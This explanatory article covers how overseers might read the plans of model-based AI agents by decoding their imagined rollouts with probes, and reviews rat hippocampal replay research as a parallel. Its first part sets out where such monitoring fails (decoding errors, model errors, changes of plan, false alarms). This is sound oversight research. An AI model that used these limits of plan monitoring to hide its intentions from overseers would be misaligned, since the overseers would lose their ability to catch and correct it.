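# Reading the plans of model-based agents by decoding imagined rollouts

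## How an agent plans with a learned model, and what reading its plan means

A model-based agent is a computer program, sometimes with a robot body, that has learned a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict what an action would lead to. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living things hold working models of the physical world and run them to predict what will happen. Programs now do something similar in board games, video games, robotics and driving.

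If an agent simulates its future before it acts, an overseer (a person or monitoring program that can stop the agent) might be able to read the simulation in time to intervene. The simulation usually consists of numbers that mean nothing to a person, so a second program has to translate them. Even a good translation may not reveal what the agent will do.

### A robot at a garden gate

A delivery robot stands at a garden gate with a parcel. It can drive straight to the front door through a flower bed, or go around by a gravel path. The state is the whole situation at that moment, including where the robot and the door are and whether anything blocks the path. The robot has no direct access to the state, only a camera image and some memory of earlier images. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, such as turning its wheels.

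Engineers train the robot with rewards, which are numbers that score each step. Suppose they give 10 points for reaching the door, subtract 1 for every step, and subtract another 3 for every step on plants. The flower-bed route has four steps, two of them on plants, so its total is 10 − 4 − 6 = 0. The gravel path has seven steps, so its total is 10 − 7 = 3. Without the penalty for plants, the flower-bed route would have the higher total, 6. The value of a state is the total reward the robot can expect to collect from there onwards. After three steps along the gravel, with four still to go, the value is 10 − 4 = 6. Many systems also shrink rewards further in the future, which this example leaves out.

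A world model is the learned component that predicts what follows from a state and an action. Most of the systems that matter here predict latent states rather than camera images. A latent state is a vector, often of hundreds of numbers, that a network called an encoder computes from the image and the memory. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), writes the model as a probability distribution, shortened here to p(z′, r | z, a). This distribution gives the chance of each next latent state z′ and reward r when the robot takes action a in latent state z.

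Running the model forward produces a rollout. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment and "rollout" for a sequence that a model generates. In Oh's procedure, the encoder turns the current image into a latent state. The policy picks an action, and the model updates its memory and draws the next latent state from the distribution it predicts. The loop then repeats from that predicted state, with no new camera image, for as many steps as the designer allows. A planner can also be used in place of the policy to try out candidate actions.

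A rollout doesn't have to reach the door. If the robot stops the rollout after three steps on the gravel, it has lost 3 points. It then adds 6, the estimated value of the place it has reached, and gets the same total of 3. At the gate, it produces one rollout through the flowers, which totals 0, and one along the path, which totals 3, so it turns towards the gravel.

### Simulated, weighed, chosen

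An overseer who could read the robot's latent states at that moment would find a rollout in which it drives through the tulips. Whether that is alarming depends on how the rollout affected the robot's decision. The robot simulated a future if its model produced that future. It seriously weighed the future if the score entered the comparison, so that a high enough score would have changed the action. It chose the future if it set out to carry it through. A robot that dropped the flower-bed rollout at the first crushed plant would have simulated the crossing but hardly weighed it. The robot at the gate scored the crossing all the way to the door, so it seriously weighed that route before choosing the gravel.

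An agent can imagine crossing the flower bed without intending to cross it. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) counts something as an intention only if the agent acts on it, because otherwise an intention would be no different from a day-dream. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) similarly require that a planning agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

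Even the chosen rollout contains more than the agent intends. Say the gravel path has a puddle, and the rollout includes wet wheels. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good if it were certain to bring about that outcome. Waiting at the gate would be as good as driving if waiting also delivered the parcel, so the robot intends the delivery. Wetting the wheels would not make waiting any better, so the wet wheels are a side effect. The 2021 paper instead follows the law in treating side effects as "obliquely" intended when they were extremely likely. An overseer doesn't have to choose between these definitions, since a chosen rollout that flattens the tulips calls for a response under either.

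A more practical worry is that a reader will mistake a rejected rollout for a chosen one. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) warn in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* of false alarms, in which someone shuts an agent down over an unsafe action it was not going to take.

### When the simulation happens, and where

The robot at the gate does decision-time planning, which means it chooses an action by simulating futures just before it acts. A second robot might instead learn by training in imagination, as the Dreamer agents do. During training, its model generates many rollouts, and a learning procedure uses them to improve the policy. Once training ends, the policy can turn camera images into wheel movements without consulting the model. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, describe this as doing the computation for planning in advance, so that the agent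 acts quickly because the policy already contains the result of many imagined futures. Decision-time planning takes more computation, but the agent can adapt to a situation that its training did not cover.

When the second robot reaches the gate, the overseer may have no rollout to read. Earlier rollouts still matter because, as Wang and colleagues note, a policy can retain biases from imagined experience after it stops using the model. The overseer could also run the policy inside the idle world model and watch which way the simulated robot goes. Chung and colleagues call this a simulation-based approach and distinguish it from reading the agent's inner state. The overseer's forecast may well be good, but it plays no part in the robot's decision.

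Both robots have a world model that engineers built in as an identifiable component. Some networks appear to plan without one. Their designers supply only a policy network and rewards, and during training the network learns to represent future actions and their effects in its internal activity. Bush and colleagues therefore define planning without requiring an explicit model, so long as the agent predicts consequences by some means. An engineer knows where to find the rollouts of a built-in model and only has to work out what they depict, but in these other networks the engineer must first find the plan, which may not take the form of a step-by-step rollout.

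### Decoders and probes

A decoder is a function that turns neural activity or latent states into something a person can check, such as a position, a picture, an action or a sentence. Some world models include one. In Oh's scheme, a decoder network reconstructs the camera image from the latent state, and this training ties the latent states to what the sensors detect. The decoder is optional, because an agent can plan with a model that cannot reconstruct the scene. If a model has no decoder, researchers can fit one afterwards to the frozen network. A small decoder fitted this way is called a probe.

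To build a probe for the robot, an engineer records the latent state z throughout a thousand drives and notes from an overhead video whether the robot was on gravel, plants or paving five steps after each recorded state. A linear probe has one vector of weights w for each of the three answers. For each answer, it multiplies w and z entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score. It then returns the answer with the highest score. Fitting the probe means adjusting the weights until its answers match the video as closely as possible. The engineer then tests the probe on held-out data, which are drives not used in the fitting, preferably from other gardens so that a good result cannot depend on the details of particular flower beds.

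A probe's score on held-out data needs a baseline. If the robot ends up on gravel in 85 per cent of cases, a probe that is right 88 per cent of the time is only slightly better than always answering "gravel". Bush and colleagues compare their probes with others given only the raw observation, which shows how much the agent's own processing adds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews another control, in which researchers replace the true labels with random ones and fit the probe again. A probe that can learn random labels can memorise, so its success with the true labels is weaker evidence about the network. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity. It tends to be high for linear probes and low for more complex ones, which is one reason to keep probes small. Under any of these controls, performance reflects both the representation and the probe fitted to it, as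 *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) notes.

The engineer fitted the probe to latent states that the encoder computed from real images, but the states in a rollout come from the model's predictions. Training encourages the two to be similar but does not guarantee it, so a probe that is accurate on encoded states may be inaccurate on predicted ones. A decoder also cannot recover information that the latent state has lost. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something that safety depends on. For example, if the engineers never penalised damage to plants, the robot's latent states might not distinguish tulips from lawn.

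### How a decoded plan can mislead

If the robot doesn't do what the overseer's screen shows, the fault may lie in the decoder, the world model, or the assumption that the robot would do what it had imagined.

In a decoding error, the decoder's output differs from what the rollout represents. For example, the robot's rollout runs over a gravel path edged with tulips, but the probe outputs "plants" because flowers nearly always meant a flower bed in the drives used to fit it.

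A model error occurs when the rollout differs from what would happen in the world. Suppose a wheelbarrow stands on the path behind a hedge, but the robot's latent state doesn't represent it. The rollout shows a clear path to the door, the decoder reports that rollout correctly, and the robot hits the wheelbarrow. Wang and colleagues give a similar example. Zidan and colleagues explain that such errors grow with the length of the rollout, because each imagined step starts from the one before. If every step carried an independent 2 per cent chance of losing track of the robot's position, a 20-step rollout would stay on track only about two times in three. Choosing among rollouts adds to the problem, because the planner looks for high scores and some rollouts score highly because the model overestimates how well they would turn out. The chosen rollout may therefore be less reliable than a typical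 one.

The robot's plan can change even when both components work correctly. Suppose the robot sets off along the gravel, as decoded, and a dog lies down in front of it. The robot then plans again and crosses the lawn. Even if nothing blocks its path, an agent that repeats its search at every step can reach a different answer one step later. Chung and colleagues give this caution about the rollouts they take from a game-playing agent. The change-of-plan category also includes the case where an overseer decoded the flower-bed rollout and did not know that the robot had rejected it.

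The three failures look alike from outside, but engineers can often tell them apart afterwards. If the actions in the rollout differ from the actions the robot took, the plan changed. If the actions match but the outcome does not, the engineers can run the decoder on latent states encoded from the real drive. If it decodes those correctly, the world model is the more likely cause. Each failure needs a different remedy. Better decoding would not help in the wheelbarrow case, where the overseer understands the plan correctly but, like the robot, is wrong about its consequences. To catch a change of plan, the overseer needs to decode again at every step, fast enough to leave time to intervene.

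### What to ask of a decoded plan

How useful a decoded plan is depends on three things. The first is whether the decoded content represents the scene in front of the agent, a future it simulated, or the future it chose. The second is whether the content predicts the agent's behaviour on held-out cases, and does so better than a forecast from the present observation alone. The third is whether the content causes the behaviour, so that changing the content changes what the agent does.

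A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the next. A probe may find the flower bed in the robot's latent state only because the camera is pointing at it. A probe may also predict the route from something that is only correlated with the choice, such as the width of the path. Belinkov's general reason for caution is that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so a high score shows that the information is present but not whether the network uses it.

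To test whether what the probe reads affects the robot's behavior, the engineer alters the latent state just enough for the probe to read "plants" instead of "gravel", and watches where the robot drives. If the robot turns into the flower bed, the probe had found something that steers it. If it stays on the gravel, the probe was probably reading a by-product. Such tests are rarer than probes. *RolloutFaith* (2026) reviews earlier interpretability tests for world models and finds that they check what the model encodes or how its outputs respond to outside changes, but do not change an internal representation once and follow the effect through later predictions. Reliable prediction is enough for an overseer who only wants a warning, but an overseer who wants to correct the plan by editing it needs evidence of cause.

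Neuroscientists have been asking these questions about rats. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. By recording many place cells at once, researchers can decode where the rat is. When the rat pauses, the same cells sometimes fire in a brief burst that runs through a whole path much faster than the rat could walk it, which is called replay. Researchers can then compare the decoded path with the one the rat takes next. They record only a small fraction of the cells, whereas an engineer can copy every number in the robot's network. However, a place cell's meaning is easier to check, because researchers can watch where the rat is when the cell fires.

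## Rats in an open arena: decoding a path before it is run

A rat that has found food in one corner of a familiar room can head back there from almost anywhere, even from places where it has never started that trip. To study how, neuroscientists implant fine wires in the hippocampus and record the electrical pulses, or spikes, of many place cells at once. Each place cell has a place field, the patch of floor on which it fires most. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) explains that these fields are stable in one set of surroundings but rearrange when the rat enters an unfamiliar enclosure. A chart of the fields in one room therefore does not work in another.

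The wires also pick up the combined electrical activity of the surrounding tissue. While the rat moves about, this signal rises and falls 6 to 12 times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. When the rat stops to eat, groom or rest, theta fades and bursts of faster oscillation appear, at 140 to 250 cycles a second, each lasting roughly a tenth of a second. These bursts are called sharp-wave ripples, and most replay happens during them.

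Place cells fire in sequence during both ripples and theta. During a ripple, the sequence can represent a path across a whole room. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay*, put the average speed of awake replay on a straight track at 4.7 metres a second, compared with the rats' running speed of about half a metre a second. During theta, cells with fields at or behind the rat tend to fire early in each cycle and cells with fields further ahead tend to fire later, so the position they represent moves forward a short way, then starts again with the next cycle. Each of these forward movements is called a theta sweep.

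Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, points out that some replay sequences trace paths the rat has never taken. The paper keeps the term "replay" for convenience, though the word suggests a memory of past events. Sequences that trace new paths are possible plans, if researchers can read them reliably.

### From spikes to a position

First, an overhead camera tracks the rat's position as it runs, and the researchers divide the floor into small squares. For each cell i and each square x, they divide the number of spikes the cell fired in that square by the time the rat spent there. This gives a firing-rate map, fᵢ(x), in spikes per second (Hz). *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013) used squares 2 cm wide and left out moments when the rat moved slower than 5 cm a second, which kept most replay out of the maps.

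To decode a burst of activity, the researchers cut it into windows of about 20 milliseconds. In each window, of length τ, they count the spikes nᵢ from every cell. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each position x:

P(x | n) ∝ P(x) · ∏ᵢ fᵢ(x)^(nᵢ) · exp(−τ Σᵢ fᵢ(x))

P(x) is the prior, the probability of each position before considering the spikes. Researchers usually make it equal everywhere so the decoder has no built-in preference for the goal. The rest of the formula assumes that each cell fires randomly around its mapped rate, as a Poisson process, independently of the other cells. A position gains probability if the cells that fired have high rates there. The exponential term lowers the probability of positions where the cells as a group should have fired more, so a lack of spikes also counts as evidence. The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

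Suppose a track has three positions, left, middle and right, with equal priors. Cell A fires at 20 Hz on the left, 5 Hz in the middle and 1 Hz on the right, and cell B fires at 1, 5 and 20 Hz. In one 20-millisecond window, A fires once and B does not fire. The two rates add up to 21 Hz at either end and 10 Hz in the middle, so the exponential term is exp(−0.42) = 0.66 at the ends and exp(−0.2) = 0.82 in the middle. Multiplying this term by A's rate at each position gives scores of 13.1, 4.1 and 0.7. Scaled to sum to 1, the scores become probabilities of about 0.73 for left, 0.23 for middle and 0.04 for right.

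Suppose that both cells fire once in the next window, and only B fires in the one after that.

| Window | Spikes | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one from A | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 2 | one from each | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 3 | one from B | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

The most probable position moves from left to middle to right, and this sequence is the decoded path. Real experiments use the same arithmetic with a hundred or more cells and a two-dimensional floor.

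The decoder treats each window separately and has no rule that favours smooth movement. But Pfeiffer and Foster moved their 20-millisecond window forward only 5 milliseconds at a time, so neighbouring windows share three quarters of their span. This overlap alone produces some of the smoothness in the decoded path.

### Checking the decoder against a visible rat

The decoder works because researchers can calibrate it against the rat's observed position. They build the firing-rate maps from spikes paired with positions recorded by a camera, and they don't use spikes from the replays.

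Researchers can use the same camera to test the decoder directly, by decoding the rat's position from its spikes while it is moving and comparing the result with where it was. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) decoded each trial with maps built only from the other trials. The median error was about 13 cm in a maze two metres across. In *Episodic-like memory trace in awake replay of hippocampal place cell activity sequences*, Takahashi (2015) obtained median errors between 6 and 13.5 cm for four rats running in a figure-eight maze. After this test, he applied the decoder to 2,820 bursts from moments when the rats stood still, and 552 of them met his criteria for a continuous path.

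An error of that size is small enough to tell one side of an arena from the other, but it applies to a running rat. When the rat stands still and its place cells trace a path across the room, video can't show whether the decoded path is right. *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* (Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues, 2024) starts from this problem. The researchers have to assume that a cell that represents the north-east corner during running still represents it during a ripple. Applying a probe to a rollout involves a similar assumption.

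The shorter time windows used for ripples make decoding harder. Pfeiffer and Foster used 250-millisecond windows to decode the running rat's position, and a cell firing at 20 Hz produces five spikes on average in that time. At the same rate, it produces an average of 0.4 spikes in a 20-millisecond window. Ripples make up for some of this because many cells fire together, but accuracy during running does not guarantee the same accuracy during ripples.

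The decoder also produces a position on its map in every window, even if the burst has nothing to do with that map. In the three-position example, the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the cells do. Unrelated bursts can occur in practice, since researchers have recorded replays of a different enclosure from the one the rat was in.

### Why a smooth path needs a shuffle test

Random activity will occasionally decode to something that looks like a path, so Pfeiffer and Foster counted a burst as a trajectory only if the rat was nearly still, total spiking rose more than three standard deviations above its mean, and at least a tenth of the cells took part. From each burst, they kept the longest run of windows in which the decoded position never jumped 20 cm or more. That run had to have at least ten steps and end at least 40 cm from where it began.

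Pfeiffer and Foster then measured how often meaningless data would meet the criteria. They used a cell-identity shuffle, which randomly assigns each cell's spikes to another cell's place field, and decoded the burst again. The shuffle preserves the timing of the spikes, including any smoothness that comes from overlapping windows, but removes their connection with places. They repeated this 5,000 times for each burst. If n of r shuffles meet the criteria, the p-value is (n + 1)/(r + 1), so 49 successes in 5,000 would give about 0.01.

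Such a test would be useless with only two cells, because swapping A and B in the example turns a left-to-right path into an equally smooth right-to-left one. But when there are two hundred cells, nearly every reassignment scatters the decoded positions across the floor.

Another common method, the time-bin shuffle, puts the windows of a burst in random order. This test is easier to pass. Place cells tend to fire several spikes in quick succession, so the decoded position may persist or drift across neighbouring windows for reasons unrelated to any path. Shuffling the windows destroys that continuity too, so almost any continuity in the real burst will look exceptional by comparison.

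The choice of shuffle can change the conclusion. Wu and Wei analysed 6,749 ripples from four sleeping rats that had not yet run on the track. The ripples contained significantly more sequential activity than time-bin shuffles, which would suggest that the hippocampus produces sequences for a track before the rat has any experience of it. The excess was not significant when they shuffled cell identity or place-field position instead. Wu and Wei suggest that this may explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether such "preplay" exists.

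Takigawa and colleagues tested how often standard detection methods report replay where there is none. They took recordings from five rats on two tracks and scrambled the cells' identities, so that the resulting bursts could not contain real replay. A method that combined two other shuffles, with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent, accepted on average 7.5 per cent of the scrambled awake bursts as replays of a given track. In a method that ranks spikes by their order, treating every spike as independent evidence raised the rate to about 17 per cent. Using one spike per cell brought it back to around 5 per cent.

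Using two tracks also let the researchers partly check their decoding, even though they had no direct record of what the rat was replaying. After finding a sequence that matched one track, they ignored the order of the spikes and tested which track the overall firing fitted better. The two measures tended to pick the same track for real sequences, and they agreed more often as the detection threshold became stricter, while agreement for the scrambled bursts stayed near chance. This is good evidence that replays concern a particular place, although it does not confirm every point along a decoded path.

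Pfeiffer and Foster used two of the more demanding shuffles, one of cell identity and one that moved each cell's field to a random position. All 2,028 trajectories had p-values of 0.02 or below in both tests, so the decoded paths are unlikely to be artefacts of the method. To learn whether the paths were plans, Pfeiffer and Foster had to compare them with what the rats did.

### A remembered goal among 36 wells

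The arena was a square black box, two metres on each side, with 36 identical wells in the floor. An experimenter could silently fill any well with chocolate milk through tubes underneath. One well, called HOME, stayed the same for the whole session. The rat drank there, then had to search for a second filled well, called RANDOM, at an unpredictable position. After drinking at RANDOM, it could return to HOME for another reward. The rat had no signal showing which well was full.

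The experimenters moved HOME every day to a well that had never been HOME before, so the rats could not rely on a long-standing habit. They also never used the same RANDOM well twice in the first 19 trials of a session, so each trip home in those trials was a new combination of start and goal. The rats took shorter and quicker routes to HOME than to RANDOM wells, which shows that they remembered the goal and could not simply smell where the milk was.

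Pfeiffer and Foster recorded four rats on two days each, with 40 adjustable bundles of wires per rat. In each session they recorded between 103 and 250 cells at once and found between 144 and 373 trajectories, which made up 25 to 44 per cent of the bursts they examined. The trajectories lasted a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 cm and two metres.

Most decoded paths started near the rat's own position, so those recorded at HOME naturally included HOME, and the informative ones were those recorded elsewhere in the arena. More of these ended at HOME than at any other well, and HOME was a statistical outlier on both days (p < 0.001). The outlier test compares HOME with the other 35 wells, so the result does not mean that most decoded paths led there. When HOME moved on the second day, the most common endpoint moved with it.

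Time spent at a place did not explain the effect, because wells where the rats had spent more time than at HOME did not show it. Recent milk at a well did not explain it either. When a rat was at HOME, its decoded paths showed little sign of the RANDOM well it had just emptied, which was never the right place to go next.

The researchers then compared each decoded path with the route the rat took afterwards and the route by which it had arrived. They drew circles around the rat, with radii increasing from 15 cm in steps of 2 cm. On each circle, they measured the angle between the points where the decoded path and the rat's past or future route crossed it. An angle of zero means the points coincide. At 50 cm from the rat, an angle of 20 degrees puts them about 17 cm apart.

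For decoded paths recorded away from HOME, the angles to the rat's future route clustered tightly around zero, while the angles to its past route were much more spread out. The difference had a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰, but the test treated every event as independent even though all of them came from four rats. The same pattern appeared in the first 19 trials, when the rat could not have been repeating an earlier trip between the same two wells. The decoded paths also matched the future route better than they matched the direction the rat was facing, so they were not just projections straight ahead of it.

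Perhaps the most telling comparison comes from trips that did not lead home. The paths decoded before these trips still matched the routes the rat then took, and HOME was less prominent in them than in the paths decoded before trips home. Bursts that always represented HOME would have predicted these routes poorly. The content seems to have varied with what the rat was about to do, as one would expect of a plan.

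Trajectories recorded at HOME, before the rat set out to search for the RANDOM well, predicted its route less accurately. Pfeiffer and Foster suggest that a foraging rat keeps changing its course, which would make the initial trajectory less informative. Those changes of course would be changes of plan, though decoding errors would look the same in these data.

Even on goal-directed trips, the decoded path matched the rat's route only loosely, and Pfeiffer's later review describes the match as "far from deterministic". Many routes closely followed the whole decoded path. Others reached the same endpoint a different way, or followed the path briefly and then left it, and a few never overlapped with it. The 2013 experiment therefore shows a strong tendency over many trips, but an observer could not have reliably predicted a rat's route from a single burst. Rats also replay paths that they go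 on to avoid, which makes such predictions even less reliable.

There is less evidence about whether these paths cause the rat to go where it goes. Pfeiffer cites an experiment in which researchers blocked ripples in awake rats, and the rats then did worse on a spatial memory task. This suggests that the rats needed something that happens during ripples. But blocking a ripple removes whatever path it contains, so the experiment did not test whether replacing a path to one well with a path to another would send the rat to the second well.

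### Theta sweeps and the direction of the goal

A moving rat's place cells also represent places ahead of it, and researchers can decode these theta sweeps with the same formula. In 2007, Johnson and Redish reported sweeps running ahead of rats at a choice point in a maze. The review *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* (2019) describes how successive sweeps can alternate between the two possible paths when a rat hesitates at a fork, so at least one sweep must represent a path the rat does not take.

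A forward sweep on a narrow track is hard to interpret because the rat usually faces its goal, moves towards it and has only one way to get there. The Honeycomb maze separates the direction the rat faces, the direction it moves and the direction of its goal. The maze has 61 hexagonal platforms that experimenters can raise and lower individually. A rat waits on one raised platform for about ten seconds, often turning around, until two neighbouring platforms rise. It steps onto one of them, the others sink, and the process repeats until the rat reaches the unmarked goal. Because the experimenters choose the two platforms partly at random, the rat often has to move at an angle to the goal.

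Yu and colleagues analysed recordings from the experiment in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation* (Ormond and O'Keefe, 2022). They decoded 137,651 theta sweeps from five rats, with about 105 place cells each. To compare the sweeps with a given direction, they represented each sweep's angle from that direction as an arrow of length 1, then took the length of the average arrow. This length is 1 if all the angles are the same and near 0 if they are evenly scattered.

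The sweeps were most concentrated around the direction of the goal, less around the rat's direction of movement and least around its head direction. When a rat moved away from the goal, its sweeps tended to run backwards past the animal, towards the goal. In four rats that learned a new goal during the experiment, the sweeps pointed more towards the new goal than the old one.

Yu and colleagues also looked at the last five seconds before each choice, when the rat did not yet know which platforms would rise. Sweeps were more concentrated around the goal before correct choices (the platform nearer the goal) than before incorrect ones. The difference remained after they allowed for the rat's distance from the goal, but with five rats the evidence is modest (p = 0.03 in a one-sided test). They found no significant correlation between the direction of a sweep and the direction in which the rat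 moved or faced shortly before or afterwards. The sweeps were therefore a fair guide to where the rat was trying to go, but would often have misled an observer who used them to predict its next step.

*Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2021) reports that, in a maze with side arms, theta sequences did predict which arm a rat would enter next, about equally well for correct and incorrect choices. This is compatible with the Honeycomb maze result if sweeps represent the place a rat is heading for. A destination at the end of a side arm determines the rat's next turn, whereas on the Honeycomb maze the next step depends on which platforms the experimenters raise.

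The Honeycomb recordings also contained replay. Yu and colleagues found 537 candidate events in which a rat was still and at least 50 cm from the goal. The decoded positions lay mostly between the rat and the goal and moved closer to the goal in the second half of the event. Their direction was related to the direction of the goal, but not significantly to where the head was pointing. Because the maze had not let the rats run straight to the goal, these events did not simply repeat recent journeys.

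This result leaves some doubt about whether the decoded paths in the open arena represented the rat's intended route or just a line towards the goal. The box had no obstacles, so the two would largely coincide, and a close match with the future route could mean either. The matches before trips to other places show that the decoded paths did not always point to HOME, but those trips may have had goals of their own. Pfeiffer and Foster noted in 2013 that nobody knew whether replay could trace the best route around a barrier. The Honeycomb maze does not answer that question, because the rat cannot know which platforms will rise and so has no detailed route to plan.

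## Rats that replay paths they do not take

Rats sometimes replay paths they don't go on to take, so an observer can't treat every decoded path as a plan. In an experiment published in 2017, Wu and colleagues let rats explore a straight track, then gave them a pair of mild shocks at one end. Afterwards the rats would run towards the shock zone, stop short of it and turn around. Pfeiffer reports that replays during these pauses reliably traced a path into the shock zone, just before the rat turned back.

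Pfeiffer takes this as a sign that the rat remembers what lies ahead and uses the memory to decide against going there. On this reading, the replay is part of planning, like the robot's rollout through the flower bed, but it represents an option the rat rejects. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (2023) offers an explanation that involves no deliberation. The rats had spent a long time on the whole track before the shock, and at first they preferred the dark half, where the shock zone was. In the paper's simulation, which generates replay from past experience and the layout of the track, replay can enter the shock zone because the animal used to go there often. The simulation does not try to match the amount or exact location of the replay that Wu and colleagues observed.

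Both explanations fit the decoded paths. They differ over whether the rat used those paths in deciding to turn around, which is hard to test on a track with only one way forward.

### Three arms, two with shocks

In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, Ormond, Serka and Johansen (2023) had four rats run laps from a large food reward to a small one and back, with a choice of three arms for the return. After some ordinary laps, the experimenters began to deliver shocks on two of the arms. The safe arm was the one the rat had used least, so any later preference for it had to be new. In the final set of free trials, the four rats made only one wrong choice between them.

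The researchers found 98 replays after the shocks began. Nearly all occurred at the large reward, where a closed door held the rat for ten seconds between laps. Only two rats replayed any paths at the entrance to the arms. One of them twice replayed a path up a shock arm and then took the safe arm. The other produced six replays there, including two pairs in which a path up a shock arm preceded a path up the safe arm. Ormond and colleagues suggest these pairs might reflect deliberation. However, they all came from trials in which the experimenters had closed two arms, so the rat had nothing to decide.

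The rats replayed the arm they would take next no more often than the one time in three expected by chance (p = 0.82). The researchers also found no preference for replaying the safe arm over the shock arms, or the arm the rat had just used. With so few replays, these tests could easily have missed a modest preference.

Ormond and colleagues think the replays probably helped store a changed map of the maze, but they do not rule out planning. Earlier experiments had linked planning both to replay of paths that rats went on to take and to replay of paths they avoided. The content of the replays alone therefore could not rule out planning, whichever of the three arms the rats replayed. The timing did not distinguish the two explanations either, because a pause at the reward comes after one choice and before the next. A better test would be whether a rat behaves differently on trials when it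 has replayed a given arm.

### A goal that moves among eight arms

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, built a maze for that test. Each trial begins with a sip of milk at a home port. The rat then holds its nose in one of two central ports for between 2 and 20 seconds, gets another sip, and chooses one of eight arms. Only one arm, the goal, provides a large reward. It stays the goal until the rat has collected a set number of rewards there, between 4 and 15. The goal then moves without a signal, and the rat has to search again.

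In this design, the arm a searching rat visited last, the arm it is about to visit and the arm that used to hold the reward are often three different arms, whereas in simpler mazes they coincide. The rat also has plenty of time to replay during the pauses before each choice.

The researchers recorded four well-trained rats. Their decoder used 2-millisecond windows and a model of movement that allowed both smooth paths and sudden jumps. Plain Bayesian decoding in 20-millisecond windows, similar to the method used in the open arena, gave the same main results. Between 35 and 47 per cent of ripples, depending on the rat, represented a part of the maze the rat was not in.

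While the rats searched for a new goal, about 20 per cent of the replays of distant arms before a choice represented the previous goal, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected by chance for any one arm. This figure covers only trials on which the rat was about to go somewhere else. The arm the rat had just visited appeared less often than chance. The arm it was about to visit appeared slightly more often than chance in two rats, but not in the other two. The pattern hardly changed once the rats were reliably returning to the new goal.

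An average could hide a link on individual trials, so Gillespie and colleagues compared correct trials with errors. If replay of the goal guides a rat there, the rat should replay it less before going to the wrong arm. Three rats showed no consistent difference, and the fourth replayed the goal more before errors. A statistical model given the number of replays of the past, future, current-goal and previous-goal arms barely did better than chance at telling correct trials from errors. The results were similar when the researchers looked only at the last replay before each choice, or only at replays that ran outwards from the centre.

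They also tested whether replay works as a warning, as Pfeiffer's reading of the shock experiment implies. A rat that had just replayed the previous goal was neither more nor less likely to go there. The rats lost their preference for the previous goal within a few trials of its last reward, but they kept replaying it more than usual for at least two more rounds of searching and returning.

Carey, Tanaka and van der Meer reported a related mismatch in 2019. When they changed the value of the rewards available to rats, replay was biased away from the outcome the rats preferred. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the content of replay in that experiment did not predict the rat's path from trial to trial. A rat might replay the less attractive option to compare it with the other, or because that place had reliably provided rewards in the past and the rat had not been there lately. Gillespie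 and colleagues favour the second explanation, and their own rats also replayed unrewarded arms more when they had not visited them for several trials. They caution that rats may not need to plan in a maze with only two familiar routes.

Gillespie and colleagues extend this explanation to Pfeiffer and Foster's open arena. In the eight-arm maze, rats replayed the current goal consistently more than other arms only after collecting at least five rewards there. In the arena, so many of the decoded paths may have led to HOME because the rats had drunk there so often. They add that the decoded paths could have resembled the future route more than the past one simply because rats tend not to replay where they have just been. This second point explains less of the evidence, because a rat that avoided replaying its last route could still replay paths in many other directions, but the decoded paths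 in the arena clustered around the route the rat took next, even on trips that did not lead to HOME.

### Evidence that replay helps with choices

Other experiments have found that replay differs before correct and incorrect choices. In 2019, Xu and colleagues reported that rats replayed the arm they were about to enter more than other arms on correct trials, but not on error trials. Gillespie and colleagues respond that the errors came mostly early in the day, before the rats had learned where the rewards were. Learning might increase both replay of the rewarded arm and the number of correct choices, without one causing the other.

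*Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* (Zheng, Hwaun and colleagues, 2021) has a similar difficulty. Four rats ran around a circular track and stopped at a marked spot for a reward. After a 30-second delay, they had to stop at the same spot without the marker. The reward stayed in one place for a whole session, so the rats had several chances to learn it. During rest periods, they developed a tendency to replay paths ending at the reward on correct trials, but not on error trials. This would make sense if rats use replay to plan, but a rat that has forgotten the location might also fail to replay paths to it. Replays on error trials that ended where the rat wrongly stopped would be better evidence of a plan.

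Zheng and colleagues also compared 2,838 theta sequences from the runs after the delay. The represented position moved further ahead on correct trials than on incorrect ones, in about the same amount of time. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0001), but whether the trial was correct accounted for only about half a per cent of the variation, so an observer could not tell from a single sequence whether the rat was about to make a mistake.

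The place where a replay happens may also matter. Takahashi had rats perform three tasks in his figure-eight maze, so that the same stretch of path could belong to different kinds of trial. He could reliably predict the kind of trial that would be rewarded only from replays at the decision point. This suggests that a study pooling replays from the whole maze could miss the ones that bear on a choice. But Gillespie and colleagues examined replays from the area where their rats paused before choosing, and found no link between those replays and the choice.

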